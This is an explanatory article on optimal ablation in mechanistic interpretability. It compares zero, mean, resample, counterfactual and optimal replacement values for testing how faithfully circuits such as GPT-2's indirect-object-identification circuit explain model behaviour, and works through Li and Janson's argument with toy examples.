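# Optimal ablation: choosing replacement values to maximize circuit faithfulness

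## Circuits and the faithfulness score

Optimal ablation is a method for testing claims about which parts of a neural network carry out a particular task. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in this field often propose that a small part of a network, called a circuit, accounts for some behaviour. They test this by replacing the signals from the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed replacing these signals with constants fitted to let the remaining circuit perform as well as it can. Such constants could make the test fairer, or they could make the circuit seem to account for more of the behaviour than it does.

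### A transformer as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Most work on circuits studies transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and a lot of it studies GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

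A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This vector initially encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Attention heads bring information from earlier token positions to later ones, while multilayer perceptrons, or MLP blocks, transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes all of these components as reading from the residual stream and writing back to it. After the last layer, the network converts the sum at the final position into logits.

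Because the residual stream is a sum, it can be separated into its terms. An MLP block in layer 5 receives the starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP block before it. The result is the same whether the block receives the total or receives each term separately and adds them up. Treating the terms as separate inputs turns the network into a graph. Its nodes are the components, plus the input and the output, and an edge runs from component A to component B wherever A's output is a term in B's input. An edge therefore directly connects even components many layers apart, although in the running code the signal between them travels inside the sum.

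Li and Janson's graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. There are so many edges partly because each attention head uses its input to compute queries, keys and values, and Li and Janson count a separate edge for each use. The match between queries and keys determines how much the head attends to each position, and the values are what it copies from there. A head in the last layer has 144 nodes before it and so 432 incoming edges. In the whole graph, 28,512 edges join two attention heads and only 157 lead to the output.

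Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the graph could also use individual neurons as nodes, or a separate node for each token position. But heads and MLP blocks remain a common choice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses them for the Pythia models, where the graph has about 81,000 edges for the 410-million-parameter model but only about 10,000 for the one-billion-parameter model, because the larger model has fewer layers and heads.

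### Circuits and their tasks

A circuit is a set of model components or edges that researchers keep, while ablating the rest, and propose as the explanation of a behaviour. They usually choose a narrow behaviour, because a circuit for one clearly defined behaviour is easier to interpret than a circuit for several. They specify the behaviour with a task distribution, which is a set of prompts, with their frequencies, that all call for the same kind of answer. Three tasks recur in the work on replacement values.

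In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of them. Wang and colleagues found by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. By their account, it finds the names in the sentence, excludes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name.

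*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) builds the Greater-Than task from sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The score is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones, and GPT-2 small scores 81.7%. The score was still 72.7% when only the paper's circuit received the real prompt and the rest of the network received a version whose start year ended in "01". MLP blocks perform much of the computation in this circuit, whereas the IOI circuit consists only of attention heads.

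The Docstring task uses Python code and a smaller model, a four-layer attention-only transformer (it has no MLP blocks). A docstring is a note inside a function that describes the function, including its arguments. In Conmy and colleagues' example, the function begins `def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option)`. The docstring has already described `state` and `size`, and the prompt ends after a third `:param`. The correct continuation is `shape`, the next argument. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ranks 14 candidate answers for each prompt: the correct argument and 13 distractors.

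### Why a test needs replacement values

Identifying a circuit for a task means claiming that the rest of the network matters little for that task. Testing this claim means running the circuit without the other components, which requires choosing values to replace their outputs. Each component in the circuit still takes a fixed-length vector as input, and that vector is a sum to which the excluded components used to contribute. Dropping their terms from the sum is equivalent to setting them to zero, which is also a choice of replacement value. Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary and add that later components might rely on the average size of the missing signal as a kind of built-in offset.

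So the experimenter has to supply a replacement value for every excluded edge. The model then runs in its usual order, from the prompt to the output. Edges in the circuit carry the real signal, while excluded edges pass their replacement values to the receiving components. Components inside the circuit recompute their outputs from these partly altered inputs, so a replacement can affect the final prediction.

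Ablation replaces a component's output with another value. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge is more precise because it changes what only one of them receives. Researchers have used zeros, averages over many prompts and values copied from a run on a different prompt as replacements. Li and Janson instead use constants optimized to minimize the loss on the task.

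### The ablation loss gap

The ablated network still produces a probability for every possible next token, and faithfulness is a matter of how close those probabilities come to the full model's. Li and Janson measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P(y) is the probability that the full model gives to token y, and Q(y) the probability that the ablated model gives to it, then

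KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens y.

Suppose that only two answers, A and B, are possible and that the full model puts all its probability on A. If the ablated model does the same, the divergence is zero. If it splits its probability evenly, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If it gives A only 1%, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6, and if it gives A zero probability, the divergence is infinite. Li and Janson use the even split to illustrate a network that has lost the relevant information, which would ideally hedge between the answers, and the infinite case to illustrate one that has received the wrong information, which may commit to the wrong answer. Much of the argument over replacement values depends on the fact that hedging produces only a small divergence, while the divergence from committing to the wrong answer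 has no upper limit.

The ablation loss gap, written Δ, is the average of this divergence over the task distribution:

Δ = average over prompts of KL( full model ‖ ablated model ).

Li and Janson define Δ a little more generally, as the ablated model's loss minus the full model's loss, with both losses measured against the full model's own predictions. The full model matches itself perfectly, so the subtracted term is zero. Δ therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only if the circuit reproduces the model's probabilities on every prompt in the distribution. If the full model were always certain of its answer and the circuit always gave that answer 80% probability, Δ would be about 0.22. Conmy and colleagues had already scored circuits by the same average divergence, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still used it in 2026.

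### Normalized faithfulness

The other common score starts from a measure of task performance, m, averaged over prompts:

F = ( m(circuit) − m(empty) ) / ( m(model) − m(empty) ).

Here m(empty) is the performance of the "empty circuit", the network with everything ablated. The measure m is usually a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. On IOI the two answers are the two names, and GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this form of the score because it gives the values 0 and 1 clear meanings. At F = 0 the circuit has the same logit difference as the empty circuit, and at F = 1 it has the same logit difference as the full model.

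Wang and colleagues used a simpler version of F that does not subtract the empty circuit's score. The model's logit difference was 3.56, and their IOI circuit fell short of it by 0.46, which leaves 3.10, or 87%. F would also be 0.87 if the empty circuit scored zero, but 0.85 (2.60 / 3.06) if it scored 0.5. The replacement values affect both the circuit's score and the empty circuit's score, which serves as the baseline, so Zhang and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each graph and each ablation rule.

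F is easier to interpret than Δ, but it is also easier to score well on. It compares only two answers, so a circuit could preserve the gap between "Mary" and "John" while moving most of its probability to an unrelated word. Δ would reflect this shift. F also compares averages, so overshoots on some prompts can offset shortfalls on others. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the share of the logit difference recovered varied widely across individual IOI prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Overshoots and shortfalls can't cancel in Δ because no prompt can contribute less than zero.

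### Matching the model or matching the answers

Researchers use "faithfulness" for two aims that sometimes conflict. Some look for the parts of a network that help it do the task well. Others look for every part that affects its behaviour on the task, including parts that hurt its performance. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims legitimate and give each its own score, computed across many circuit sizes. The performance score is the area under the curve of F, and higher is better. The matching score is the area between that curve and the line F = 1, and zero is best. A circuit with F = 1.2 does well on the performance score but is penalized on the matching score for differing from 1.

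A loss can likewise compare the ablated model's predictions with either the correct answers or the full model's predictions. On the 0.7% of IOI prompts where GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name, a loss based on the correct answers rewards a circuit for preferring the right name, while a loss based on the full model's predictions penalizes it.

Li and Janson score a circuit by comparing its output with the full model's, mainly because a circuit scored on correct answers can outperform the network it is supposed to explain. A network trained on all kinds of text may give up some accuracy on one task to do better on others. Removing the components responsible would raise the circuit's score but hide part of what the network does on that task's prompts. IOI may be an example. Wang and colleagues found heads, which they named Negative Name Movers, that lower the logit of the name they attend to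 and so work against the right answer. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge to avoid high loss when it is wrong. Comparing the circuit with the full model gives researchers a reason to keep these heads in the circuit.

Comparing the circuit with the full model also takes fewer prompts to get a stable estimate, because the model supplies a whole probability distribution for each prompt, whereas a text supplies only a single next token. And anyone studying the strongest existing model has no better model from which to obtain a more accurate distribution. Li and Janson concede that the two standards may give very different results, since GPT-2's predictions are far from the true statistics of text. But matching the model seems the right standard for explaining a particular network, because the network's errors are part of its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle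 more crudely when they count how often the circuit picks the model's answer, right or wrong.

The choice of replacement values is still open, and a circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on how the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in several ways without changing the circuit itself. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only at those outside the circuit. The original test had given 87%, while some of the alternatives gave more than 100% or less than zero. Some of these choices have a natural answer, since a circuit made of edges should be tested by ablating edges. But there is often no natural choice of replacement value, which raises the question of whether one may choose the value that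 gives the best score.

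## Zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation

Before Li and Janson proposed choosing replacement values to maximize a circuit's faithfulness score, researchers chose them by rules that didn't depend on the score. The common rules are zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, which differ in how much of a component's usual signal they preserve.

### The rules on one prompt

Let A(x) be the output of component A on prompt x, and let a be the vector that replaces it. Several rules take a from other prompts x′ in the task distribution, and E[...] is the average over such prompts. Some rules also use a function π that turns a prompt into a matched one. Li and Janson describe the matched prompt as "neutral", meaning that it keeps most aspects of the original but lacks the information the task depends on. For IOI, Wang and colleagues put three different random names into the same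 sentence, so no name occurs twice and neither of the first two is the right answer.

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Suppose A is an attention head that copies the answer, "Mary", to the last position.

| Rule | Replacement value a | What the head now contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | E[A(x′)] | A blend of the answers to all the prompts in the task |
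| Resample | A(x′) for one random x′ | "Nora", if x′ is "When Gary and Nora went to the school, Gary gave a ring to" |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | Some mixture of the names in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(x′))] | A blend of names from many such three-name prompts |
| Peak | For each number in the vector, its most common value over the x′ | The head's most usual output, number by number |

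The same rules work for edges.

Counterfactual ablation is the only rule in the table whose replacement value depends on the current prompt, so Li and Janson call it a partial ablation and the others total ablations. Resampling counts as total because its random value is drawn independently of x. A counterfactual mean is total only if it is a single constant for the whole task. If researchers compute a separate mean for each sentence template, the value still carries information about which template the current prompt uses.

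Suppose a component outputs a single number that is close to 2 on 70% of prompts and close to 12 on the other 30%. Zero ablation sets the output to 0 and mean ablation sets it to 5, values that never occur in normal operation. Peak ablation sets it to 2. Resample ablation sets it to about 2 on roughly 70% of runs and about 12 on the rest. Mean ablation averages the values before the network processes them, whereas resample ablation runs the network with each value and then averages the losses. Because networks are nonlinear, the two methods can give very different results.

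### Zero and the mean

Zero ablation is the simplest rule, needs no data and works on any task. It also removes everything the component contributes, including the part of its output that is the same on every prompt, so the circuit has to produce the behaviour without any of that contribution.

An example shows why Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary. If we edit a model so that one head always adds a constant vector c to its output and another head in the same layer always subtracts c, the sum stays the same and the model behaves as before. But zero ablation of the first head now leaves an uncancelled −c in the residual stream, so the ablation score changes even though the computation has not. Mean ablation avoids this problem because the first head's mean also shifts by c.

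A zero activation is less unusual in a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a series of posts discussed below, acknowledges this but adds that researchers rarely know how a model handles dropout internally.

Mean ablation keeps the component's usual offset. As Miller and colleagues explain, it deletes information that varies across a set of prompts and preserves information that is constant. The choice of prompts therefore matters. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so a component that signals "a name comes next" has almost the same output on all of them. The task mean preserves this signal, while a mean over ordinary text would remove most of it. Every IOI prompt also repeats a name, so the task mean preserves a general signal that some name has occurred twice. A mean over three-name prompts, which contain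 no repetition, does not preserve that signal.

Mean ablation has not always done better than zero ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of feature maps (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image) in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, so Morcos and colleagues used zero in all their other experiments. This is probably due in part to the networks' use of the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. For a unit that is usually off, zero is a common value, while the mean may be rare. The outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks in a transformer don't pass through such a function before they enter the residual stream.

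### The most common value

Peak ablation replaces a neuron's activation with an estimate of its default value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama suggest that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing it responds to, and that this default is often, but not always, zero. They also suggest that ablating a neuron to a constant does harm both by removing what the neuron had computed about the input and by adding noise that grows with the distance between the constant and the default. To estimate the default, they sort a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins of width ε and find the fullest bin. If this bin starts at y, the replacement value is its midpoint, y + ε/2.

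They tested the rule by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in four models, in steps of 10%. With half of these neurons ablated, the language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 51.3% of the time under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation, compared with 60.1% for the intact model. Under resampling, its accuracy was between 18% and 27%. But in an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation did about equally well, and in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, zero (11.2%) and mean ablation (10.5%) beat peak ablation (6.4%) when 90% of the neurons were ablated.

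The poor result for resampling is weak evidence about its use in circuit work, because Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from runs on random characters, random tokens or generated text. In circuit work the values come from another prompt for the same task, which is much closer to the original. Peak ablation treats each neuron separately, so it may combine values that are each common but never occur together. It is still a precedent for optimal ablation, since it also replaces zero or the mean with a constant meant to be better. However, it chooses that constant by how often the network produces it, without using the score.

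### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

The most developed argument for resampling comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which describes a method for testing detailed hypotheses about how a network computes something. Suppose a small network receives three numbers. A researcher believes that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C is irrelevant. If this is right, A's output on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its output on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both cases. C's output should be interchangeable with its output on any other input. The algorithm starts at the network's output and works backwards, making every kind of swap that the hypothesis permits. If average performance falls, something in the hypothesis is wrong or missing.

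A plain circuit doesn't specify what its parts represent, so testing it this way requires only unrestricted swaps everywhere outside the circuit, which amounts to resample ablation.

Redwood Research justifies resampling by defining a component as unimportant if the network may depend on general properties of its output, such as typical size and spread, but not on anything specific to the current prompt. Resampling tests this by substituting the component's output on a random other prompt, which comes from the component's usual distribution but has no connection to the right answer. The definition can't require the network to ignore the output entirely, because researchers could then replace the output with enormous numbers without doing harm, and that would break almost any real model.

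Zero and mean ablation, by contrast, change the distribution itself. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three examples of problems this can cause. The simplest is that the mean may be a value the module never outputs. For example, if the module's outputs form a ring, their mean is in the empty centre.

In another example, a model predicts a number, and replacing one module's output with its mean happens to raise the predictions, even though the module is irrelevant to the data under study. Mean ablation then makes the module look important on a subset where the predictions are usually too high, because it makes them worse, but it improves them on a subset where they are usually too low.

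The last example has three modules, M1, M2 and M3, in a network trained with dropout. The network normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout disables M2, it falls back on M3 and does almost as well. Ablating M2 to zero, or to a mean of zero, triggers this fallback, so performance barely changes and M2 seems to have done nothing. A resampled value looks like normal activity from M2, so the fallback stays off and performance drops. According to the appendix, the example is somewhat unrealistic. But it illustrates a risk of choosing constants by their score, since a constant can make a circuit look sufficient by switching on a mechanism that the network was not using.

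The main objection to resampling is that it pushes the model towards another prompt's answer. In the IOI example, the ablated head promotes "Nora", and the circuit has to overcome that push to produce "Mary". Miller and colleagues saw this effect in a task where Pythia 2.8B names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Replacing every activation with its average gave about 33% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Replacing the activations with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gave 0%. The results differed even though both replacements removed all of the model's information about the original athlete. The difference can be especially large on Δ, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers.

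Resampling is a fair test of the claim that the ablated components are completely irrelevant to the answer. If replacing their values with values from another prompt changes the answer, the components carry information about it and the claim is false. Most circuits, however, are approximations that leave out many components with small effects. Resampling these components removes a little evidence for the right answer and adds some evidence for a wrong one. A drop in the score mixes these two effects, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing.

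Resampled values may also be inconsistent with each other. Each is normal on its own, but one head's output may come from a sentence about Nora and another's from a sentence about Paul. Causal scrubbing normally uses one random prompt for all the unimportant inputs to a given node and draws a new one for the next node. Its appendix argues against drawing a separate prompt for every unimportant node, partly because a component's inputs should keep some of their usual correlations, though it leaves open which correlations matter. Even with a single shared prompt, the resampled values still conflict with the real signal inside the circuit.

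According to *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, the method can fail to reject false hypotheses because effects cancel out on some tasks. It compares averages over many inputs, so gains on some inputs can offset losses on others.

### Matched prompts

Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict by changing as little as possible. The matched prompt has the same template, store and drink as the original, so the replacement values conflict with the circuit only on the names. Li and Janson consider this the main reason for the method's popularity. They think it may be the best of the rules before theirs at measuring the loss of information alone, provided that good matched prompts exist.

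Counterfactual ablation needs pairs of matching prompts, which often don't exist. The two prompts must have the same tokens at all but a few positions, because the activation at each position in one run replaces the activation at the same position in the other. If one sentence were a word longer, a verb's activation might replace a name's. Matching is easy for IOI and Greater-Than because their prompts come from templates. For more general behaviour, such as continuing ordinary prose, it may be impossible to say which words to change. Even where matching works, researchers have to devise a new way to do it for each task, and Li and Janson point out that this involves subjective judgment.

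They also object that a matched prompt reveals information about the current one. In Greater-Than, where 1701 might replace 1732, every component outside the circuit still receives the right noun and century. If the model needs these to do the task, the circuit gets credit for the task without having to supply them. A researcher who wants to know only how the model handles the last two digits may consider this an advantage because it holds the rest of the sentence fixed, but the result then applies only to that narrower question.

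The counterfactual mean, which Wang and colleagues used for their IOI circuit, averages activations over many matched prompts. This reduces the influence of any particular wrong name, and because the mean is a single constant for the task, it contains no information about the current prompt. Someone still has to design the matched prompts, and like any mean, it may be a value that never occurs. It also depends on the number of prompts averaged.

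### How the score of one circuit moved

Miller and colleagues, whose retests greatly changed the IOI circuit's score, use "resample" more broadly than the table above. They take replacement values from individual three-name prompts, which is a form of counterfactual ablation. For mean ablation, they average over counterfactual prompts.

Wang and colleagues got their 87% result by ablating the heads outside the circuit, using means over about seven prompts per template, and leaving each circuit head intact only at the token positions where they thought it mattered. But they had described their circuit as a set of edges, and ablating whole heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, even those outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated those edges too, the median share of the logit difference recovered rose to well over 100%. They found this troubling because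 this version of the test best matched the original hypothesis. The result also suggests that some of the unlisted connections had been reducing the model's preference for the correct name.

The drop from means to individual values was statistically significant when ablating heads (p = 0.00001) but not when ablating edges. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. A likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names, which push the model towards wrong answers, and averaging over more prompts reduces these traces.

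The score also depended on the order of the names and on the method of averaging. Sentences in which the repeated name comes first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John ...", scored higher than those in which it comes second. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages also gives substantially higher results than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did. For example, if the model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on both, the ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the ratios (300% and 60%) is 180%. On the real prompts, the middle half of the percentages spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

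Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. The discoverers of the Docstring circuit had replaced the outputs of whole heads with values from individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that when edges were ablated instead, the choice between individual values and means made a large difference, and might have led the discoverers to trust their circuit much less or more. The circuit for athletes' sports also scored far lower with individual values. Miller and colleagues add that its discoverers were trying to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find a complete circuit, so the low score doesn't refute them.

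Their clearest evidence comes from a network whose algorithm is known in advance. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program outputs, at every position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge in the compiled network carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation of this edge destroys the positional information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Replacing the edge's value with one from a different input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave it out.

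Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic search methods on this program and one other, using circuits of the first kind, which include such edges, as the correct answers. But the methods replaced values with those from other inputs, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits to match that kind of replacement and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered these circuits perfectly.

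They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. The network's handling of positions belongs in the circuit only if one counts it as part of the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to anyone who takes that behavior as given and wants to know how the model selects the name. The example of ordinary text shows that mean ablation suits this purpose only if the mean is taken over IOI-like prompts.

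The conclusion is convincing for zero versus mean ablation, which remove different information, but it fits some of the other results less well. A mean over seven prompts is a noisier estimate of the same quantity as a mean over a hundred, and nobody would choose the noisier one to define a different task. The variation therefore reflects both different questions and measurement error.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

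Researchers have not settled on one rule since. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), so that each neuron has few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. They froze everything outside the circuit at its mean over the pretraining data, which is much broader than the task data. The rest of the network therefore could not supply the circuit with information that is constant across the task but unusual elsewhere.

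Gao and colleagues chose the mean even though they think full confidence in their circuits will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it "much harder" to meet causal scrubbing's requirement that every irrelevant node accept any value from its pretraining distribution. They think little is lost by using the mean, and they respond to Redwood Research's objections to it. They argue that unnatural values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that even then these values should hurt performance much more often than they help. Unpredictable effects should also lower the score on average, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. As a safeguard against missing variation, Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance collapsed.

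Gao and colleagues' argument is plausible for a mean, which nobody selects for its effect on the score. It does not extend to constants that an optimizer has chosen because they improve it. The separation is incomplete even in their own work. Their search selects nodes partly by the loss that results from freezing the others, and they then fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits. They say it is unclear whether this last step is principled in general.

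They also explain why they did not use matched prompts. In one task, the model must track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, which varies between pairs. Swapping activations within a pair therefore leaves the name unchanged, so the test misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt. Matched prompts made good scores substantially easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. Counterfactual ablation can therefore be too lenient, although random resampling may be too harsh.

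Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also mainly use mean ablation. They found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on a subject-verb agreement task. They report zero ablation separately, describing it as simpler but more likely to produce activations outside the normal range.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) set components to zero in their main experiments, which cover six tasks and five models. They repeat the experiments with means as a check and report that their conclusions hold with either replacement value. They remove the circuit itself and measure how far accuracy falls. An unnatural replacement value would make the circuit look more important than it is in this test, so they compare the fall with the effect of zeroing a random set of components of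 the same size and type. One of their main findings is that removing the circuit for one task often harms performance on other tasks about as much, at least for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks.

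## The definition of optimal ablation and the argument for it

Li and Janson want an ablation to measure the best the model could have done on the task without the component. They derive the replacement value from that goal instead of picking a replacement rule first.

### What the question requires

Doing well here means having a low ablation loss gap Δ. The question is also about one particular model, so only the component's value may change and all the weights stay fixed. If the weights could change too, the answer would be trivial, because the prompt is still available after the ablation and a good enough predictor could work out from it whatever the component had supplied. Much of the statistical literature on variable importance considers the best possible predictor, whereas Li and Janson ask how much one network relies on one of its parts.

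Running the model "without" a component means replacing the component's output with a value that contains no information about the current prompt. M(x) is the full model's prediction on prompt x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when the vector a replaces A(x), the output of component A. In a total ablation, a may be a constant or a random draw, as long as it is statistically independent of x. Adding random noise to A(x), another common technique, is only a partial ablation because the noisy value still resembles the original.

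Even a mean can break this rule when prompts differ in length, as IOI prompts do. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is its own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Many replacement values meet these conditions. If two ablations both remove all information about the prompt, but one leaves the model with a higher loss, the removal can't fully explain that loss. Li and Janson therefore look for the lowest loss that any total ablation can reach.

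### Deletion and spoofing

Deletion is the harm from losing what the component computed about the prompt. If an attention head normally signals which name occurs twice in an IOI sentence, later components no longer receive that signal. Spoofing is the harm from what the replacement value puts in its place, and Li and Janson distinguish two kinds. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, so that it answers "Nora" to a sentence about Mary and John. Or the replacement may contradict the signals from the rest of the network. Later components then receive a combination that never occurred in training, so training has not ensured that they respond to it sensibly.

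Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and the first kind of spoofing with a classifier that has two possible prompts, x and x′, and two labels. The classifier relies entirely on component A to tell the prompts apart. It assigns probability 1 to the first label for x and to the second label for x′.

Suppose the two prompts are equally common, and replace A's output with a constant. The classifier now gives the same prediction for both prompts. If it gives the first label probability q, its average loss is

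−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = ½, where it equals log 2. (The paper prints this value as log 0.5, which is negative and so can't be a divergence.) No predictor that is unable to tell x from x′ can do better, so log 2 is the price of deletion. Resampling inserts the other prompt's value on half of all runs, which gives the correct label zero probability. Its average loss is therefore infinite, although it removes no more information than the constant does.

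A real language model never gives a token exactly zero probability, but the difference remains large. If the full classifier is 99% sure of its label on each prompt, an even split gives a loss of about 0.64 and a swapped value gives a loss of about 4.5, so resampling averages about 2.25. Using the resampling score as a measure of lost information would overestimate the loss by a factor of more than three.

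### The optimal constant

Li and Janson define the optimal constant a\* as the value of a that minimizes

g(a) = average over prompts of L( M(x, a), M(x) ),

where L is the loss of the ablated model's prediction measured against the full model's. With the KL divergence as the loss, g(a) is simply Δ for an ablation that always inserts a. For a circuit, a is the whole list of constants for the excluded components, and the minimization covers all of them together. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson approximate it by gradient descent.

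They then prove that no total ablation has a lower Δ:

1. A total ablation draws its replacement value from some distribution. (Zero and mean ablation always draw the same value.) Its Δ is the average loss over all prompts and all draws.
2. Sort the runs by the value drawn. Because the draw is independent of the prompt, the runs that received a particular value a contain the same mixture of prompts as the task as a whole. Their average loss is therefore g(a).
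3. So Δ is an average of g(a) over the values drawn.
4. By definition, g(a\*) is no higher than g(a) for any a. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so Δ can't be lower than g(a\*).

The second step fails for counterfactual ablation, where the replacement value depends on the prompt. This dependence can make the loss arbitrarily low. In the extreme case, replacing A(x) with itself gives a Δ of zero.

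The result holds only for the exact minimizer. Gradient descent returns an approximation, which could in principle do worse than the mean. The result also requires that the constant can take every value available to the method it is compared with. In their circuit experiments, Li and Janson fit one vector per component and use it at all token positions, whereas their mean ablation has a separate vector for each position. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the shared constant will do better than mean ablation there, although it did in practice.

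The guarantee also holds only for the task distribution and loss used in the minimization. A constant fitted to IOI sentences may do worse than the mean on ordinary prose, and one fitted to a small sample may do worse even on new IOI sentences. The constant with the lowest KL divergence needn't give the best logit difference. Zhang and colleagues chose constants to minimize the divergence over the whole vocabulary and found that this did not ensure that a circuit would reproduce the model's exact errors.

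The argument also depends on Δ averaging the losses of separate runs. If a researcher instead averaged the model's predictions over many resampled values and then calculated the loss of that average, the loss could be lower than with any constant. Suppose that the two-prompt classifier assigns all probability to one answer whatever the constant, so its average loss is always infinite. The average of its predictions over resampled values would still be an even split, with a loss of log 2.

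Optimal ablation has the lowest Δ by construction, so its low score is not evidence that it measures the right thing, and that claim needs a separate argument.

### A component that the network squares

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half, and the network squares this value to get its output. The loss is the squared error. The full network outputs 0 or 16, while replacing the component's output with a constant a makes the network output a² on every prompt.

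| Rule | Replacement value | Output | Loss when the full model outputs 0 | Loss when it outputs 16 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 256 | 128 |
| Resample | 0 or 4 | 0 or 16 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 16 | 144 | 80 |
| Optimal | √8 ≈ 2.83 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The average loss for a constant simplifies to

g(a) = 64 + (a² − 8)².

The best guess of the output without knowing the component's value is 8, halfway between 0 and 16, which gives an average loss of 64. This is the loss from deletion, and it doesn't depend on a. The second term, spoofing, adds 64 under zero ablation and 16 under mean ablation. It also adds 64 under resampling, because both values that resampling can draw are equally far from a neutral guess.

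The component never outputs 2.83, but using that value does no harm here because its square is the best possible guess. Squaring −2.83 gives the same guess, so more than one constant can achieve the lowest loss.

In the example, optimal ablation leaves only the loss due to deletion because squaring can produce an 8. Suppose the network instead outputs 16 whenever the component's value is above 3, and 0 otherwise. The full model behaves as before, but every constant now leads to an output of 0 or 16 and a loss of 128. Deletion accounts for only 64 of this, and optimal ablation can't remove the rest. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, since every value available to a component may convey at least weak information. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that represents uncertainty.

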